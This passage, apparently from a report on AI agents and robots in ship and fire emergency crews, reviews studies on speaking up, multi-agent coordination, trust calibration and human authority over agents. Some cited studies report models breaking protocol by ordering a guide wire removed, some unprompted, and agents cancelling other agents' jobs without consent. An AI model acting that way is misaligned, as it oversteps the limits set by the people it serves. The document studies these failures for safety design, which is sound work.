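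Wu and colleagues found that models spoke up more often than people in one comparison. In a survey of 1,013 Swiss nurses and doctors, 79 per cent said they would object if a doctor wanted to perform a lumbar puncture without a recent blood test. The models objected every time in a similar task. But the survey measured what people said they would do, and its result was an average over several versions of the situation, including ones with a less senior doctor. There is still some reason to expect models to have an advantage, because they have no career to lose and no memory of past reprimands.

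There were exceptions, mostly from the models' own judgement. In a resuscitation task, a surgeon asked the model to shock a patient who had a guide wire in a vein. Three flagship models refused, but in 89 per cent of their runs they then ordered the wire removed so that they could give the shock. The team's protocol forbade that too. Two of the models did the same without being pressed. A crew can't assume that an agent that resists pressure will follow the rules when left alone.

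An agent can also do harm by speaking up if it delays the crew. If an agent had asked the fire officer in Klein and colleagues' study why he was ordering his crew out of the burning house, the question might have used up the minute they had to escape. A crew could therefore let an agent question an order to go in or stay in, but never an order to get out, because a crew that withdraws by mistake can usually go back.

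The benchmark does not closely resemble either kind of emergency. The partners were programs, nothing physical was at stake, and team members took turns typing, so no model had to wait for a gap in radio traffic or speak over shouting. Language models also judged what the model under test had said, and those judgements determined when the scripted teammate gave way. People who checked 40 of the judgements agreed with 33. Tasks based on accident reports were the easiest, perhaps partly because the famous accidents were in the models' training data, so an unfamiliar fire would be a fairer test.

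### One agent for everyone, or one each

A ship might give each repair party its own agent or have a single agent serve them all from the central station. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 office-like scenarios where several people wanted things from a limited supply. When each person had their own agent, the agents could message each other in some runs but not in others.

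Separate agents did worse than a single agent in every setting. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for them. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, a team of agents that could talk achieved 30 per cent, and a team that couldn't talk achieved 7 per cent. Agents also stopped taking part as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank each other's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run.

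A simulated clinic is closer to damage control, where reports of damage arrive in pieces from different people. Urgent patients ring a fully booked clinic, and the agents have to find each of them a place before a deadline. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, a team of agents running on the model GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 93 per cent of the time, and a single agent on the same model succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When the facts arrived in pieces over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 57 per cent, while the single agent's was 93 per cent.

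Across the clinic scenarios, teams that couldn't send messages did at least as well as teams that could, for four of the five models. With Opus 5, teams without messaging succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, against 69.5 per cent for teams with it. All the agents could read the same calendar and patient notes, so they could coordinate by looking at what others had done. A damage plot can help a crew coordinate in the same way, provided that agents update it promptly and people trust it to be current.

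Missing information was only part of the problem. In 57 per cent of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed a patient whose facts had come in pieces, the agent dealing with the patient had every fact but still didn't make the booking. Plain instructions worked better than more conversation. When Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what it heard from other callers and make the booking before ending the call, success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A single agent without these instructions reached 84.3 per cent, though it might have improved with them too.

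These agents served people with competing wishes, whereas everyone in a repair party wants the fire out, so the losses could be smaller in a crew. But repair parties compete for pumps, people and drones, and Wu and colleagues' conflict tasks suggest how an agent might handle that. When a partner pushed and threatened to walk away, flagship models accepted the worse split in 81 per cent of runs. The deals were still worth 95 per cent of the best total, so this would rarely matter much, but it would if the officer who argued hardest got the only drone while the other party had someone missing.

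A single agent avoids most of these failures, but it conflicts with how ships organise damage control, which has to keep working if the central station is lost. It would be better to give each repair party an agent that can work alone, let the central agent set priorities while the connection lasts, and write down beforehand which fires and spaces take priority if the connection fails. In another setting from Paliskara and colleagues, telling every Opus 5 agent the order of priority worked about as well as adding a leader.

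### Right once and right every time

An agent that makes the right report once may not make it the next time. Wu and colleagues ran each test three times, and a model got the same result, pass or fail, in all three runs only about 80 per cent of the time.

A crew needs an agent to be right every time, because a search team may ask about dozens of similar rooms and nobody will know which answer is wrong. If an agent were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 30 rooms would be 60 per cent.

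More reasoning may not help an agent to see better. In Wu and colleagues' tests, extra reasoning effort made models much more likely to notice a neglected email or an unowned alarm, but these were all presented as text. A drone's agent could volunteer more reports without getting any better at telling a casualty from a rolled-up mattress. Its reports should therefore include what the camera showed as well as the conclusion. For example, adding "warm shape, one metre long, behind the second bunk, poor view" to "casualty found" lets a firefighter judge whether the conclusion is right.

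### Fitting reports onto a crowded channel

A machine can volunteer information without tiring, but its reports take up airtime. If a report and its acknowledgement took ten seconds, a drone that announced a scanned room every 15 seconds would fill two-thirds of the channel by itself. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that the best human teams in fast-moving work convey their intentions without sharing every piece of information. They argue that a machine partner must likewise judge what is worth sharing and when.

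The timing of a report matters because other people may be waiting to speak. As a rough calculation, if news of a warm bulkhead has a one-in-ten chance of making the scene leader act two minutes sooner, reporting it saves 12 seconds on average. The report takes ten seconds, so it is just worth sending on a quiet channel. If three people are waiting to speak, it delays them by 30 seconds in total and should go on the damage plot instead. Some delays matter more than others, though, and two minutes' warning of a sagging ceiling is worth interrupting anyone.

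Text messages could reduce radio traffic, but they bring delays. In a comparison of voice and typed messages in the drone task, Cooke and colleagues found that recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly, though teams with shorter delays did better. A firefighter in gloves and a mask would take longer than these participants, who were sitting at keyboards, so text suits the central station better than the hose team.

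The language-model systems now in development for emergency crews leave open many questions about what agents should report, anticipate and volunteer. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that lets one operator direct several drones in ordinary language, with search and rescue and firefighting among its intended uses. Of its five language-model agents, one interprets the order, one keeps the schedule, one finds places on the map, one prepares the flights for the operator to approve, and one writes a short summary afterwards. The researchers have demonstrated the prototype on real drones and ground vehicles but give no measurements of how well it works.

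Merritt and colleagues want updates to be concise, timely and easy to audit, and they warn that strong alerts can draw an operator's attention away from the wider scene. The summary they describe follows a command, so it mostly confirms what the operator expects. An unrequested report needs its own trigger, so a crew could agree on a short list of findings that always justify a spoken warning, such as a person found, a blocked exit or a sudden rise in heat, and have the agent put everything else on the plot.

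When an agent reports only if something is wrong, its silence can mean that all is well or that it has stopped working. The synthetic pilot went silent in four missions. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, the software retired agents that had returned five empty replies in a row, and 75 later calls to them went unanswered. The callers included at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got a booking in time. A small mark on the plot that the agent must renew every few seconds would show the crew that it is still working, without using the radio.

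## Trust: relying on an agent as far as it deserves

Even when a crew knows an agent is still working, the crew has to decide whether to act on each of its reports or send someone to look. Trust guides that decision, and a crew can go wrong by trusting the agent too much or too little.

### An attitude and a behaviour

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. They argue that beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance if circumstances allow. A hose team may trust a drone but have no time to launch it. An exhausted investigator may distrust a sensor but act on its reading anyway, because going to look would use up his air. A brigade therefore can't predict what its crews will do from their stated trust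 in a machine alone.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Lee and See's example of over-reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

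Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers forget how rare the event is. Suppose a drone scans 1,000 rooms, ten of which hold a casualty. It detects nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the empty rooms. That makes nine true alarms and about 50 false ones. With roughly 85 per cent of the alarms false, a crew could soon stop responding to them.

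They also describe automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without considering what work is left for people. On the *Shadwell*, for example, the damage control assistant had to click 48 times to clear a list of dead hydrants. Abuse can lead to both of the other errors, because an officer busy clearing messages has little attention left for judging them.

### When to act without checking

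*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) identifies three causes of poor reliance, two of which are mistakes in comparing a machine with the alternative. People may not notice that they could do the job another way, or they may misjudge how useful the machine or the alternative is. A short calculation makes the comparison explicit.

Let *r* be the probability that a report is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *d* the cost of the delay while someone checks. Assume for now that the check always finds the truth. Acting unchecked costs nothing when the report is right and *L* when it is wrong, so the average cost is (1 − *r*)*L*. Checking costs *d* every time. Acting unchecked is therefore cheaper when

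(1 − *r*)*L* < *d*, or equivalently *r* > 1 − *d*/*L*.

If a wrong report costs 100 and a check costs 5, in whatever unit the crew uses for harm, the threshold is 0.95.

Now suppose the crew believes that a drone is right 98 per cent of the time. It expects to lose 2 per report by acting without checking, which is less than the 5 for a check, so it acts. But smoke has cut the drone's reliability to 85 per cent, so the crew loses an average of 15 per report, 10 more than if it checked. Over 20 reports, it will act on three wrong ones on average, when it expected fewer than one.

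The opposite mistake, trusting the drone too little, does less harm in this example. If the drone is right 98 per cent of the time but the crew believes the figure is 85, the crew loses 5 by checking each report, when relying on it would lose only 2 on average. An unnecessary check wastes at most *d*, whereas misplaced reliance can waste up to *L* − *d*. This favours caution when a check is quick, but *d* is not always small. On the *Shadwell*, crews had only nine minutes to protect the compartment above a fire, so a five-minute check would have taken more than half the available time.

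The threshold also depends on what the report leads people to do. Suppose a drone's "room clear" reports are right 99 per cent of the time. If missing a person counts as a loss of 1,000 and searching the room by hand as a loss of 5, the threshold is 0.995. The drone falls short of it, so the crew should still search. Acting on a false warning to get out wastes a few minutes, but stopping to check a true one could kill the crew. When the loss from acting on a false warning (*L*) is smaller than the loss from checking (*d*), the threshold falls below zero, so the crew should leave even if most such warnings turn out to be false.

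Real checks also miss some wrong reports, which makes them less worth waiting for. If a check catches a share *c* of the wrong reports, the threshold becomes 1 − *d*/(*cL*). In the first example, a check that catches half of them lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90.

### Keeping up with the conditions

An agent has no single reliability. Suppose half of a drone's reports come from clear air, where it is right 98 per cent of the time, and half from thick smoke, where it is right 85 per cent of the time. With the same costs as before, three policies give these results:

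| What the crew does | Average cost per report |
|---|---|
| Acts on every report | 8.5 |
| Checks every report | 5 |
| Acts in clear air, checks in smoke | 3.5 |

A crew that knows only the overall figure, 91.5 per cent, would check every report. That is the right choice given what it knows, but it wastes time on reports from clear air. The crew's trust lacks resolution, Lee and See's term for how closely a person's trust follows differences in what a machine can do. The crew also needs to judge each of a machine's functions separately, since the same drone may measure heat well and find people badly.

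Crews have little chance to learn these figures at real fires. If a crew accepts a mistaken "clear" report and moves on, it won't discover the mistake until someone, perhaps from another crew, finds the casualty, possibly hours later. Crews learn only from reports that someone checks, and a crew that trusts its drone checks few of them.

Crews also see too few of a drone's reports to judge how reliable it is. If a drone is right 85 per cent of the time, a crew that checks ten of its reports has a one-in-five chance of finding all ten correct. To be reasonably confident that the drone is right more than 95 per cent of the time, the crew would need to see 59 correct reports in a row, and another 59 in smoke to be as confident of it there. Hardly any crew will see that many at real incidents, so crews have to learn most of this in training.

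### Following a robot out of a building

The best-known evidence of over-reliance in a fire comes from a staged emergency at Georgia Tech, where Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016).

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot remotely. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. The volunteers then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, while artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing with lit arms to an exit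 at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. Half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

The researchers tried other failures on 16 more volunteers. In one version, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, during the emergency, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most people in that version did not leave through the door they had entered by, which was the safe way out, and some obeyed the robot. That group had only six people, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers.

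These numbers are so small that even if a fifth of all people would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all 13 volunteers would follow it. The main experiment is also not a clear case of over-reliance, because the hallway the volunteers knew was full of smoke, and a robot that struggles to find a meeting room might still be able to find the exits. The experiment does show that the robot's bad performance minutes earlier made no visible difference to whether people followed it. The dark room is better evidence that people followed a robot when they shouldn't have.

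Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) later found similar behaviour in a larger experiment, reported in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*. They set off a smoke alarm without warning during sessions with 112 people. A robot offered to lead the participants to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95 per cent followed it.

People are more selective about following a robot when they see it on a screen. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* reviews an online simulation in which a robot either led people all the way out or directed them to the next robot along the route. Some participants had seen the robot make a mistake, and some saw a crowd running the other way.

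| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them out, % | Followed robots that pointed the way, % |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75 | 27 |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60 | 19 |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45 | 2 |
| A mistake and a crowd going the other way | Under 12 | 3 |

The crowd discouraged people from following the robot more than the robot's mistake did. Firefighters would probably also hesitate to follow a machine if they saw colleagues heading the other way, but a firefighter alone in a passage with a drone has no such warning.

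### When a robot fails at a shared job

People react much more strongly when a robot keeps failing at work they share with it. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play a computer game in which a person and a software robot moved boxes out of a house against the clock. One person could carry a light box alone, but a heavy one needed both partners. Everyone played twice, and for half the players the researchers made the robot fail in the second game. It broke eight boxes, put four in the wrong place and went for three out of order.

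Those players' trust fell from 4.15 out of 5 to 1.44, while the other group's barely changed. The average time the players who lost trust took to answer the robot's calls for help rose from 15 seconds to 30, while the other group's fell from 12 seconds to 7.5. The researchers found no significant effect on how often people asked the robot for help, how often they carried boxes with it, or how many boxes they broke themselves.

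Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that a failing machine makes its human partner less trustworthy too. The evidence is modest. Response times varied enormously, so a few very slow players may account for much of the increase. The players may also have been sensible rather than unhelpful, since crossing the map to lift a box achieves little if the robot will probably drop it.

Either explanation could cause trouble in a crew. Firefighters who have learned to ignore a robot's calls may be slow to respond when it gets stuck in the hatch they need to escape. The officers in Colebank's study also lost confidence in their supposed agent within a single session.

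### Rank and blame

Trust in an agent can also change while its reliability stays the same. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, asked 31 people to guide aircraft past a danger zone while an agent recommended routes. Each person had a two-star rank. The agent had one, two or three stars and appeared either as a human-looking face with a voice or as a silent, machine-like image. Every version had a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent, so a person whose trust exactly matched the agent's reliability would have relied on them all equally.

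In Gall and Stanton's study, the odds that participants would accept a recommendation were 1.56 times as high for a one-star agent as for a three-star one, although the researchers had expected people to defer to a human-like agent with a high rank. The odds were also higher for human-like agents than for machine-like ones. When things went wrong, participants blamed three-star human-like agents more than one-star ones, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.92 points on hard missions.

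The findings about rank have a serious weakness, because participants may hardly have noticed the ranks. They rated each agent as a leader or a follower, and their ratings were almost identical however many stars it had. Gall and Stanton therefore urge caution about any finding involving rank. The analysis of trust also counted 8,195 separate decisions from just 31 people, which can make a chance difference look like a real effect. And it treated steering an aircraft by hand as a lack of trust, though a busy player might have found that quicker.

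The study is therefore a weak basis for giving agents a low rank and a better one for leaving off faces and stars altogether. These features may change how far people rely on an agent, but they give no information about its errors. Blame also matters in practice, because a crew that blames a senior-looking agent for a missed casualty may not ask why nobody checked its report.

### Trusting a new partner at once

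Emergency crews often work with people they have never met, as the base and city firefighters did at *Bonhomme Richard*. Researchers use the term "swift trust" for the provisional trust that lets such a group start work. It rests on appearances and on what people bring with them, such as the reputation of the organisation that sent them. Crews would also depend on swift trust to work with a drone that a neighbouring department brought.

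Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, studied how such trust forms and breaks. They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter to search a space of about 200 square metres for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. Experimenters drove the robots by remote control, but no participant voiced suspicion of this. Participants could inspect some pipes alone but had to call a robot for others. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes midway through the search. The tablet displayed a warning of a possible communications problem, and anyone who then called a robot saw the message "Robot is unavailable".

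Those participants trusted the robots significantly less afterwards than the others did. They sent the robots about 35 messages during the search, compared with 12 for the others. They also took longer to finish, at 8 minutes 28 seconds compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds. The extra time is shorter than the outage, so it could come entirely from waiting for the robots rather than from lower trust. They did about as many joint inspections as the others, because they resumed these when the robots started responding.

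The interviews show that people had little information for judging the robots. One participant thought they looked like well-made Mars rovers, and another dismissed them as toys. Some trusted them because a university had brought them. Several thought one robot was faster than the other, although the hardware was identical. When the robots stopped responding, some people assumed a signal fault, while others found them rude or selfish. One first suspected a technical problem but wondered about the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls.

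Most participants thought a proper explanation could repair trust. With a message such as "Signal lost, robot continuing its route, try again in three minutes", they would have known that calling repeatedly was pointless and that they should inspect other pipes first. It would also have prevented much of the extra messaging, which would take up a shared radio channel on a fireground.

### Why professionals report distrust

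Firefighters seem much less willing to trust robots than students in a smoky corridor. Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*, describe a project with the professional fire brigade in Graz, Austria. They write that fully autonomous robots are not yet feasible in disaster response, partly because emergency forces don't accept them. They give no survey figures, but Boonyard and colleagues heard something similar in Thailand, where crews waited for a human pilot to confirm a drone's alerts.

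Expertise may explain part of the difference. An evacuee in an unfamiliar building may have no better guide than the robot, whereas a firefighter knows other ways to search a room. The hazardous-materials officers in Beuker and colleagues' survey were less willing than others to follow an agent's advice, but that doesn't show whether experts are better at judging when to rely on agents or simply rely on them less. Milivojevic and colleagues' study included only one firefighter, so it can't be used to compare firefighters with the public.

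The Georgia Tech researchers suggested another explanation, that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. Other results make it doubtful that pressure alone has this effect. In the study by Centeio Jorge and colleagues, players were also under time pressure, but they lost trust in a failing robot. In Gall and Stanton's study, the odds that people would accept the agent's advice were less than half as high on hard missions as on easy ones, though the data were unevenly split between the two.

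According to Wagner's slides, the Georgia Tech volunteers gave the emergency low marks for realism, and few of them noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Perhaps they followed the robot because it held their attention, rather than because they trusted it. If so, a brightly lit robot could also mislead a firefighter who doesn't particularly trust it.

I think the way researchers measure trust explains more. The evacuation studies recorded where people walked, whereas the evidence of professional distrust is mostly what people say, and what people say often doesn't match what they do. In Wagner's review, evacuees' recorded movements often conflict with their own accounts. In Centeio Jorge and colleagues' game, reported trust fell sharply, but only one of four measures of behaviour changed significantly. Some of Gall and Stanton's participants wrote that three stars had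 made them trust an agent more, but as a group they accepted more advice from agents with one star.

The questions also differ, since a firefighter can reject the idea of a fully autonomous robot and still follow its arrow when there is nothing else to go by. A drill that gave firefighters and students the same faulty robot would help to separate these explanations. Until someone runs one, a chief shouldn't assume that crews who say they distrust a drone will check its reports in thick smoke.

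### Confidence displays and explanations

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or show clearly when they are malfunctioning. No robot will work perfectly, so robots must show when they are malfunctioning. But the researchers' experiment suggests that a warning may not be enough, because people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken.

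A robot's messages can add to over-reliance by raising people's trust without making the robot more reliable. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it explained itself. This adds to over-reliance if the crowd is going the right way. Apologies and promises can have a similar effect if they come at the right moment. Wagner's slides report that 23 per cent of people trusted a robot after a mistake when the message came early, compared with 70 per cent when it came just before they had to choose an exit.

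In an experiment with an online search game, a robot's comments on its own performance moved people away from the right decision. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) had people decide in each of ten rounds whether to add a robot's findings to the team's map before seeing how good the findings were. The robot's comments began in the third round. When a robot that had been doing well warned that it would be unable to identify targets, the number of people who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. When a robot that had been doing badly apologised and promised to improve, the number rose from 10 to 18.

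The results are preliminary, and participants began to ignore the messages after two rounds. They could do this because the game showed them the robot's score after every round. A search crew gets no such score, so a misleading message could influence the crew for much longer.

Explanations are more useful when they help people fix a problem. Frering and colleagues mention an earlier study in which trust and performance both improved when a robot explained why it had failed to plan a movement. An operator who learns that debris is blocking the robot's left side, for example, can clear it or choose another route, whereas an apology gives them nothing to act on. In 2022, the Graz project was also still planning to have its robot estimate its own certainty and hand back some control when that was low.

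A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the agent is right. If a drone displays 98 per cent in smoke, where it is right 85 per cent of the time, the crew will be more likely to make the mistake the figure was meant to prevent. A drone that works half in clear air and half in smoke could display 91.5 per cent on every report and be accurate on average, but the crew still wouldn't know which reports to check. The display has to distinguish the two conditions to bring the average loss down from 5 to 3.5.

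Newer systems such as Caltech's mITRAR make explanations easier to produce, but the published account of its 2026 trial doesn't show whether the explanations improve decisions. For language-model agents, the inconsistency that Wu and colleagues found between runs suggests a crude test of confidence. A crew's software could ask the model the same question three times and send a person to look whenever the answers differ. This would catch some errors that vary between runs, but not those the model makes every time. If smoke hid a casualty from the camera, for example, all three answers would probably be wrong.

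It may be more useful for a drone to display the conditions it searched in than a confidence percentage. A firefighter at the door can compare "thick smoke, half the floor visible" with what they see, but cannot judge "85 per cent". The brigade can also decide beforehand how much smoke is too much, and have crews search by hand any room that a drone reports clear in worse conditions.

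## Authority: who may order, stop and overrule an agent

When a drone only reports that a room is clear, the crew can check the room before relying on the report. Other agents shut valves, close doors or drive through the scene based on their own readings. A crew that doubts one of these agents needs someone with the authority to stop it and enough time to do so.

### Five rights and one responsibility

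Authority over an action is made up of several rights, and different people or machines can hold them:

- Propose: suggest an action to someone who can permit it.
- Approve: permit an action that a person or machine has proposed.
- Act: carry out the action without asking anyone further.
- Stop: hold an action before it starts, or halt it afterwards.
- Overrule: replace the decision with a different one.

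The *Shadwell*'s control system had different authority for different tasks. It could start the water mist by itself, but it could only propose where to post people with hoses. The damage control assistant decided whether to accept those proposals and could override the system's use of the mist.

Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. A machine can have authority to act, but nobody can discipline or prosecute it, so responsibility stays with people. When an agent acts within its authority, responsibility often falls on a commander who neither approved the action nor had a chance to stop it. A navy can fix this by giving the commander a workable way to stop the agent, or by holding the people who wrote the agent's rules responsible for what it does within them.

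Researchers call an arrangement that avoids the mismatch "meaningful human control", an idea that comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes two conditions that philosophers have proposed for it. The "tracking" condition requires the machine to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, such as the chance that someone is still in a burning room. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the machine to properly understand what it can do and what is morally at stake.

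The paper reports a 90-minute discussion among five experts. One pointed out that an operator who can intervene and has the authority to do so is, strictly speaking, in control, but not necessarily in meaningful control. All five thought that an operator too overloaded to catch the robot's mistakes lacks meaningful control. Several added that a designer can supply some of the control in advance. Such a discussion can clarify what meaningful control is, but it can't establish how often real crews lose control.

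### Approval, veto and the time to use it

If no officer answers, an agent that needs approval does nothing, while an agent that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. During a fire, officers often don't answer because they are busy, hurt or cut off.

A veto is real only if there is time to use it. Let *N* be the time an officer takes to notice the agent's warning, *U* the time to understand whether the action is wrong, *S* the time for a stop order to take effect, and *E* the time from the warning until nobody can undo the harm. The veto works only when

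*N* + *U* + *S* < *E*.

An officer may have the authority to stop an agent but too little time to use it. Suppose a fire starts in a ship's machinery room, and an engineer may still be inside. The agent stops the fans, closes the doors and vents, sounds a warning, and 30 seconds later floods the room with enough carbon dioxide to smother the fire, which is also enough to kill a person. The officer in the central station takes 12 seconds to notice the agent's message among the others, 20 seconds to ask the repair party whether the engineer came out, and 5 seconds to cancel. That adds up to 37 seconds, so the officer cancels 7 seconds after the gas starts flowing.

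A distinctive tone and a list of who is in the room, shown beside the message, might cut the total to 14 seconds. But the veto also has to work when officers respond slowly. If they need 14 seconds in half of all fires and 40 seconds in the other half, the average is 27 seconds, which is within the limit, yet the veto comes too late in half of all fires.

Giving the agent different rights over each step is safer. It may stop fans and close vents without approval, because the crew can reverse both, provided that anyone inside can still open the door by hand. It should not release the gas until a named person has accounted for everyone. The programme's figures for the *Shadwell* suggest that the compartment above a fire may not ignite for about ten minutes, so there is often time for a two-minute head count.

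When nobody answers, an agent should wait if acting would do more harm on average than waiting. Let *w* be the chance that the action is wrong, *H* the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and *D* the harm if a right action doesn't happen in time. The average harm is then (1 − *w*)*D* if the agent needs approval and *wH* if it acts unless vetoed. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that someone is in the machinery room, a death counts as 1,000 and letting the fire burn counts as 10. The average harm is 20 if the agent releases the gas without an answer and 9.8 if it waits, so it should wait. With water mist, a mistake may only soak some stores. If that counts as 1 and happens 10 per cent of the time, the average harm is 0.1 if the agent acts and 9 if it waits, so it should act.

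If the fire is next to the ammunition, releasing the gas becomes a better choice than waiting. If the harm from letting the fire burn is set at 100, the harm from waiting is 98 and the harm from releasing the gas is still 20. The captain should decide this case beforehand, because choosing to release the gas means accepting that the agent will sometimes kill a member of the crew.

A weakness of requiring approval is that people may approve whatever the machine has already selected. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a NASA assistant that risked encouraging this. Ten pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire, with and without the assistant. When the risk to the mission reached 50 out of 100, the assistant recommended a response, such as landing every drone, and preselected it on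 the screen. The pilot could ask why, change it or choose something else. The assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, situational awareness or trust, though ten pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### An experiment on morally hard decisions

Some decisions may call for a person even when time is not short. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested a form of variable autonomy, in which control of a decision moves between person and agent as the situation changes. The agent kept the less morally sensitive decisions and passed the rest to a person, who could take any decision back from the agent or return it.

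The researchers worked with the Rotterdam fire brigade to find out what makes a decision sensitive, then asked 54 people to rate example situations. From the ratings they built a formula for each of four decisions: whether to search for victims or fight the fire, whether to extinguish a fire or evacuate a victim first, whether to send firefighters in to find the source, and whether to send them in to rescue someone critically injured. For the last of these, when the building is dangerously hot and the victim is far from the source, the score on a scale from 0 to 6 is

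*M* = 6.47 − 0.05*R*,

where *R* is the number of minutes before the building could collapse. With 50 minutes left the score is 3.97, and with 20 minutes left it is 5.47.

Each of 72 volunteers, mostly young graduates, then played two rescue games lasting up to 15 minutes, in which an agent searched 14 offices. One agent handed the volunteer any decision that scored above 3.5, and the other handed over only those above 5. So at 50 minutes, the first agent would ask the volunteer whether to send in a rescuer, while the second would decide by itself. The researchers chose these limits because they fall on either side of 4.2, the score at which people in the survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding.

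| Measure | Agent that kept most decisions | Agent that passed most on | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the person | 18.6% | 70.6% | Set by design |
| Trust in the agent's ability, 0 to 7 | 5.65 | 5.92 | No |
| Trust in the agent's morality, 0 to 7 | 5.44 | 5.81 | Yes |
| Meaningful human control | 46.9% | 50.6% | Yes |

The control score was the lowest of five component scores: how much control people felt they had, how well they knew the situation, how well they understood the agent, how appropriately they reassigned decisions, and how responsible they felt. The small gap in the final score is partly due to the score's definition. Missing a decision that they should have taken back lowered people's scores, and they could miss one only with the agent that kept most decisions.

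When the more autonomous agent kept a decision that scored 4.2 or higher, volunteers took it back only 27 per cent of the time, even though they had the right to intervene and could see the score on screen. The 4.2 limit is an average of other people's comfort, so some volunteers may have had good reason to leave the decision with the agent. Still, a brigade shouldn't assume that officers will use a veto just because they have one.

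Volunteers took back more decisions when the agent listed the good and bad consequences of each option than when it showed how much each factor had added to the score or gave no further information. However, the explanations did not significantly affect the control score. Most volunteers rescued every victim, and neither the explanations nor the agent's autonomy affected the number rescued.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people would rather be more involved than have more autonomous agents, but the evidence is weak. Only 38 of the 72 volunteers noticed that the agents differed. Of those, 22 preferred the agent that passed more decisions to them, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference. If people had no preference overall, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

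The formulas also conflict with the time condition for a veto. Under them, a rescue decision becomes more sensitive as collapse approaches, and the choice between extinguishing and evacuating becomes more sensitive when smoke spreads fast, so the agent passes more decisions to people when they have less time to make them. That may be morally right, but the brigade then needs an officer who has no other duties at that moment.

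### Naval agents that propose plans

TNO, the Dutch institute where Beuker and colleagues designed their gas-cloud agents, has developed a system for warships that keeps the final decision with people. Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues, in *IMMENS*, describe how it works:

1. The command team sets its aims and any limits on what the ship may do.
2. A program called the director scores the ship's situation against those aims. Injured sailors, for example, lower the score for the safety of personnel.
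3. The director asks other agents, each in charge of some of the ship's systems, for ways to raise the score. One might offer a helicopter evacuation.
4. The director combines their offers into a plan, checks that they don't compete for the same equipment, and puts the plan to the command team, which decides.

The team can also call up a "play", a plan template the crew has rehearsed, and leave the agents to fill in the details. Plays save time because the commander gives one short order and everyone knows roughly what will follow. The commander exercises some control in advance by choosing what goes into the play.

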